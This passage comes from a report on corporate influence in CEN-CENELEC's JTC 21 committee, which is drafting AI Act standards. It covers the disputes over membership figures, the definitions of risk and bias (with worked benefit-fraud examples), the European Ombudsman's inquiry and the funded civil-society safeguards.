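| Date | Published January 2025 | Launched March 2025; the Commission cited it in February 2026 |
| Method | Searches of LinkedIn and other websites | Questions about nationality, gender and interests represented |
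| People counted | 143 | The Commission gave no figure |
| Companies and consultancies | 55% | Less than half, by implication |
| Everyone else | 45%, including 16% from academia and think tanks and 9% from civil society | More than half: civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" |

Corporate Europe Observatory could find only people whose involvement in JTC 21 was mentioned online, by themselves or by others. The sample may contain too many consultants, since those looking for clients have more reason than civil servants to advertise their membership, although the group saw no reason to assume that the result was skewed. It could not confirm every person's claim to be a member.

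The questionnaire is harder to assess. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission gave neither the number of responses nor the exact percentages, and the results are on a platform that requires a login. If civil society experts were keener than others to answer questions about diversity, the questionnaire would have overstated their share.

The two counts may also differ in how they classify consultants. The 143 people in Corporate Europe Observatory's count include 54 from corporations and 24 from consultancies. If the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent in a questionnaire, corporations would make up only 38% of the sample, which would support the Commission's conclusion. The Commission did not explain whether "independents" included consultants working for companies.

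The Commission has also contradicted itself. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", although it had no official statistics. The committee's membership may have changed by the time of the questionnaire, or the Commission may have counted consultants as industry in January.

Nobody outside the committee can settle the question, because the experts' affiliations are confidential. The Commission's digital department said in August 2025 that it held no documents showing them. The Commission had earlier suggested that anyone who wanted to see the minutes could join a national body and ask to take part, but the committee's code of conduct would then restrict what that person could reveal about other participants.

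A few national bodies publish the membership of their AI committees, which decide how each country votes in JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees. Civil society had 4% of the members in France and two of the 89 in Britain. These lists are better evidence than LinkedIn profiles because the national bodies published them. They support the claim that industry has a majority on the committees that decide the votes, but only for three countries.

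The proportions also don't show who does the work. An anonymous officer of one national committee said that about twenty people keep track of the drafts and at most five write them.

### Reported methods of influence

For the same investigation, Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting. Several asked for anonymity, partly because of the confidentiality rules.

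| Reported method | Who described it |
|---|---|
| Employees of one company, nominated by different countries, back each other | Camille Dornier, formerly of the consumer group BEUC, and an anonymous expert |
| Companies pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where they have no office | Anonymous sources |
| Companies submit their internal policies as a basis for the first draft | Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties |
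| Companies lobby for international standards to contain recommendations instead of requirements | An anonymous expert |
| Companies delay European work to keep decisions at the international level | Unnamed interviewees, as a suspicion |

The first method uses the way the committee recruits experts. A company with branches in several countries can pay to join each country's standards body and ask for a place in each delegation. Dornier recalled an expert defending a comment by a colleague from the same company, whom another country had nominated. The anonymous expert had seen people from seven countries express similar views before realising that they "all have the same line manager". Because working groups decide by consensus, one company's view can look like broad agreement when people from seven countries express it.

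The published lists make these accounts more credible, since Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM all have people on both the French and British committees. But neither Dornier nor the anonymous expert named a company or the passage under discussion. Colleagues may also agree without being told to, because they have the same training and experience.

The claim about consultants is the hardest to check because consultants don't have to declare publicly who is paying them. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people in JTC 21. A consultant could be working for a large technology company, a small manufacturer or no client, and the other participants in meetings hear only the consultant's name and country.

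Shrishak's account of company policies comes from a named participant with long experience of standard-setting, but it describes a general practice and includes no example of a JTC 21 draft that began this way. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair at the time, confirmed part of the motive when he said that many participants preferred "best practice" to enforceable requirements and that global companies wanted European standards close to international ones.

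Microsoft employees also regularly lead at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A delegation leader must present its national committee's agreed position, but one anonymous expert said that a skilled delegate can still sway others by asking a question at the right moment or supporting a proposal without enthusiasm.

Corporate Europe Observatory also asked whether it was a conflict of interest for Microsoft to host a JTC 21 meeting in its Dublin office in February 2024. The Commission replied that the host country's standards body chooses the venue, and that a university hosted the next meeting. The venue is weak evidence of influence over a definition, whoever chose it.

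The Commission's more general answer is that standards need industry's expertise. That justifies a large role for companies, but it doesn't justify hiding which experts work for the same company.

### Risk to an organisation or to people

The best-documented dispute over a definition in JTC 21 was about "risk". ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, already existed when JTC 21 began work on the AI Act's quality management duty. An anonymous expert active in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies had pressed hard for JTC 21 to rely on the existing standard for this duty. Marta Janczarski, a Microsoft employee, had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

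Other experts thought the standard didn't fit the law. Hallensleben explained that the standard deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act deals with products. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what suited the Act and replacing the rest. The dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year.

The Commission later ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 for this duty, partly because of that standard's concept of risk. ISO's general standard on risk management, ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the objectives of the organisation using the standard. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The Commission said in January 2025 that ISO uses the term for organisational risk, while the Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

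Suppose a benefits agency uses software to look for fraud among 100,000 people. The software flags 1,500 of them, and the agency stops their payments at once. The software is right about 500 and wrong about 1,000, who each wait three months for their money.

The agency can first calculate the risk to itself. Correct flags save it €4,000 each, or €2 million in total, while wrong ones cost it €300 each in staff time, or €300,000 in total. The agency is €1.7 million better off and has wrongly flagged only 1% of the people it checked, so its managers could reasonably describe the software as low-risk.

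The risk is very different for the 1,000 people. If each was receiving €900 a month, each goes without €2,700 over three months, or €2.7 million in total. Some fall behind on their rent, and paying them back later doesn't reverse an eviction. The agency's savings from catching fraud don't compensate them.

The choice of definition also affects which precautions seem worthwhile. Suppose that for €500,000 the agency could have staff check every flag before stopping a payment, and that this would prevent 900 of the 1,000 mistakes. Preventing those mistakes would save the agency only €270,000 in staff time, so the checks would leave it €230,000 worse off. The checks therefore aren't worth the money if risk means risk to the agency, but if it means risk to the people, the benefit is that 900 of them avoid three months without income.

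An agency could make protecting claimants one of its own objectives, which would make the two calculations more similar. But under ISO's definition, that would be the agency's choice. The anonymous expert feared that the definition would let companies "balance off profit against human rights". Nobody had challenged the definition in SC 42, the international committee, until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law.

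The companies that reportedly wanted the international standard for this definition did not get it. The only evidence that they wanted it is anonymous testimony. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that companies had deliberately prolonged the argument. The delay helped companies with high-risk systems, because late standards were one reason lawmakers postponed those companies' duties. However, experts who sincerely disagreed about the standard could have taken just as long.

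The Act's definition also doesn't settle which risks are acceptable. If 100 people still lose their payments by mistake after the agency introduces its checks, somebody must decide whether that is acceptable. JTC 21's separate standard on risk management is supposed to help with such decisions. According to ETUC, by November 2025 the working group had answered requests to reconsider its definitions and was examining requests about the risk management process. Because the drafting is confidential, outsiders can't tell who wanted the definitions changed or what changes they wanted.

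### Measuring bias

The international vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, defines bias as a systematic difference in how certain objects, people or groups are treated compared with others. The definition is neutral, so a standard for the AI Act must also help companies decide which differences are unacceptable and how to measure them.

The fraud software shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose that 20,000 of the 100,000 people were born abroad.

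| | Born abroad | Born in the country |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 150 |
| Wrong flags | 700 | 300 |
| Wrong flags as a share of people checked | 3.5% | 0.375% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 67% | 67% |

The software is badly biased by the first measure, since it is over nine times as likely to wrongly flag somebody born abroad as somebody who wasn't. It treats both groups alike by the second, because two-thirds of its flags are wrong in each. The supplier would prefer a standard using the second measure, while a claimant born abroad would prefer the first. Both percentages are correct, and technical expertise alone can't determine which one a fair agency should try to equalise.

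JTC 21 could also avoid choosing by requiring companies to compare results for different groups, record what they find and consider improvements. The supplier could do all this and still sell the software unchanged. If the standard instead limited one group's rate of wrong flags to, say, twice another's, the software would fail by the first measure.

Hallensleben acknowledged that standards bodies tend to focus on processes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Shrishak warned that a company could "tick all the boxes" for finding and correcting bias in its data while the harm continued. One good reason to prefer a process is that a fixed limit suited to detecting benefit fraud might be wrong for cancer screening, where missing an illness can be worse than a false alarm. But a process is also more predictable for companies, and it doesn't prevent them from selling a system that performs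 badly for one group.

The title of JTC 21's draft, "Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias", suggests that it will cover measurement as well as procedure. The European Commission's checklist for assessing standards calls for reproducible tests and clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. If JTC 21 merely told companies to use "suitable" measures of bias, the Commission would have a reason to refuse the standard. A clear but lenient measure would be harder to refuse, unless it conflicted with the Act.

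### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint about the committee to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. It proposed using the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise on new laws, as a model.

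The Ombudsman opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. She sent the Commission thirteen questions and asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their employers. She also questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the content of standards or for how standards bodies produced them, which was hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's rulings.

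In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the work in detail and check the final drafts, but maintained that the technical content was up to CEN and CENELEC. It rejected the expert-group rules as unsuitable. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, so applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude every company that develops AI systems and deprive the committee of those companies' knowledge.

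That is a good objection to banning people with conflicts of interest, but it doesn't apply to publishing whom they work for. The French, British and Dutch bodies already identify the members of their AI committees. The Commission had also cited data protection, but CEN and CENELEC could publish the number of experts from each company without naming anyone. It also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, and that somebody would have to assess how publishing the committee's membership would affect their business model. CEN and CENELEC sell their standards, so free drafts might cost them money, but a list of employers would hardly do so.

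The European Ombudsman wrote again on 30 April 2026. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the committee and how it tried to include other groups, but transparency remained a problem. The Court had ruled that the public must have access to finished standards with legal effect, but had not decided whether there was also an overriding public interest in the minutes and participant lists. The Ombudsman asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission could legally require more openness.

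The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary in her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

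The European Ombudsman announced the outcome two days later under the headline "Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI". She had not ruled against the Commission, though the headline could give that impression. She was judging the Commission's conduct, so her finding didn't settle whether large companies dominate JTC 21. The Commission doesn't have to follow her suggestions, so the experts' affiliations may stay confidential.

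### How well the safeguards work

The EU funds four organisations to represent interests that might otherwise be missing from standards committees. The amounts below are yearly averages for all their standards work, not just AI.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | EU funding | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Smaller companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
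| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

These organisations help draft the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements. Several people from civil society also told Corporate Europe Observatory that their work in the drafting groups was improving the protection of fundamental rights.

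But the four organisations have no vote, and one of them, Small Business Standards, represents small companies. The Commission's evaluation found that EU funding covers most of the costs of taking part, but the organisations still struggle with the length of the process and a shortage of standard-setting skills. Giorgi described combining everyone's comments while attending meetings as a full-time job. An anonymous expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents.

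The funded organisations also have no automatic right to join the international committees, where much of the wording begins. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found an editor listed for seven of those international standards, and six of the seven worked for companies. So a consumer group may first see a definition only after experts from several countries have agreed on it.

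The Commission's review is the strongest safeguard, as its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows. Seven Commission officials observe the committee, and the February 2025 review of the drafts found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission has also chosen to assess the AI standards itself. It previously relied on the consultancy Ernst & Young for such assessments, but that firm has people in JTC 21 and works for companies in the industry.

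The Commission reviews whether a standard satisfies the law, not which company proposed its wording. If the Act allows several definitions of a term, as it does for "acceptable" risk, the Commission may therefore have to approve one that favours companies. Rejecting a standard would also cause more delay, and companies and governments would partly blame the Commission for it.

Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard, even after it is cited in the Official Journal. By then, companies may already have designed products around the standard's definitions. The Commission also decides what to do about the objection, so a government that disagrees with the Commission's assessment has to persuade it to change its mind.

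If the standards are inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" to replace them. This power gives CEN and CENELEC a reason to take the Commission's criticisms seriously. In February 2026, the Commission had no plans to use it and said it would reconsider only if a finished standard failed its review. It was considering guidance instead to cover the gaps left by late standards. Guidance could explain what the Commission means by risk or bias, but a company that followed it would get no presumption of conformity.
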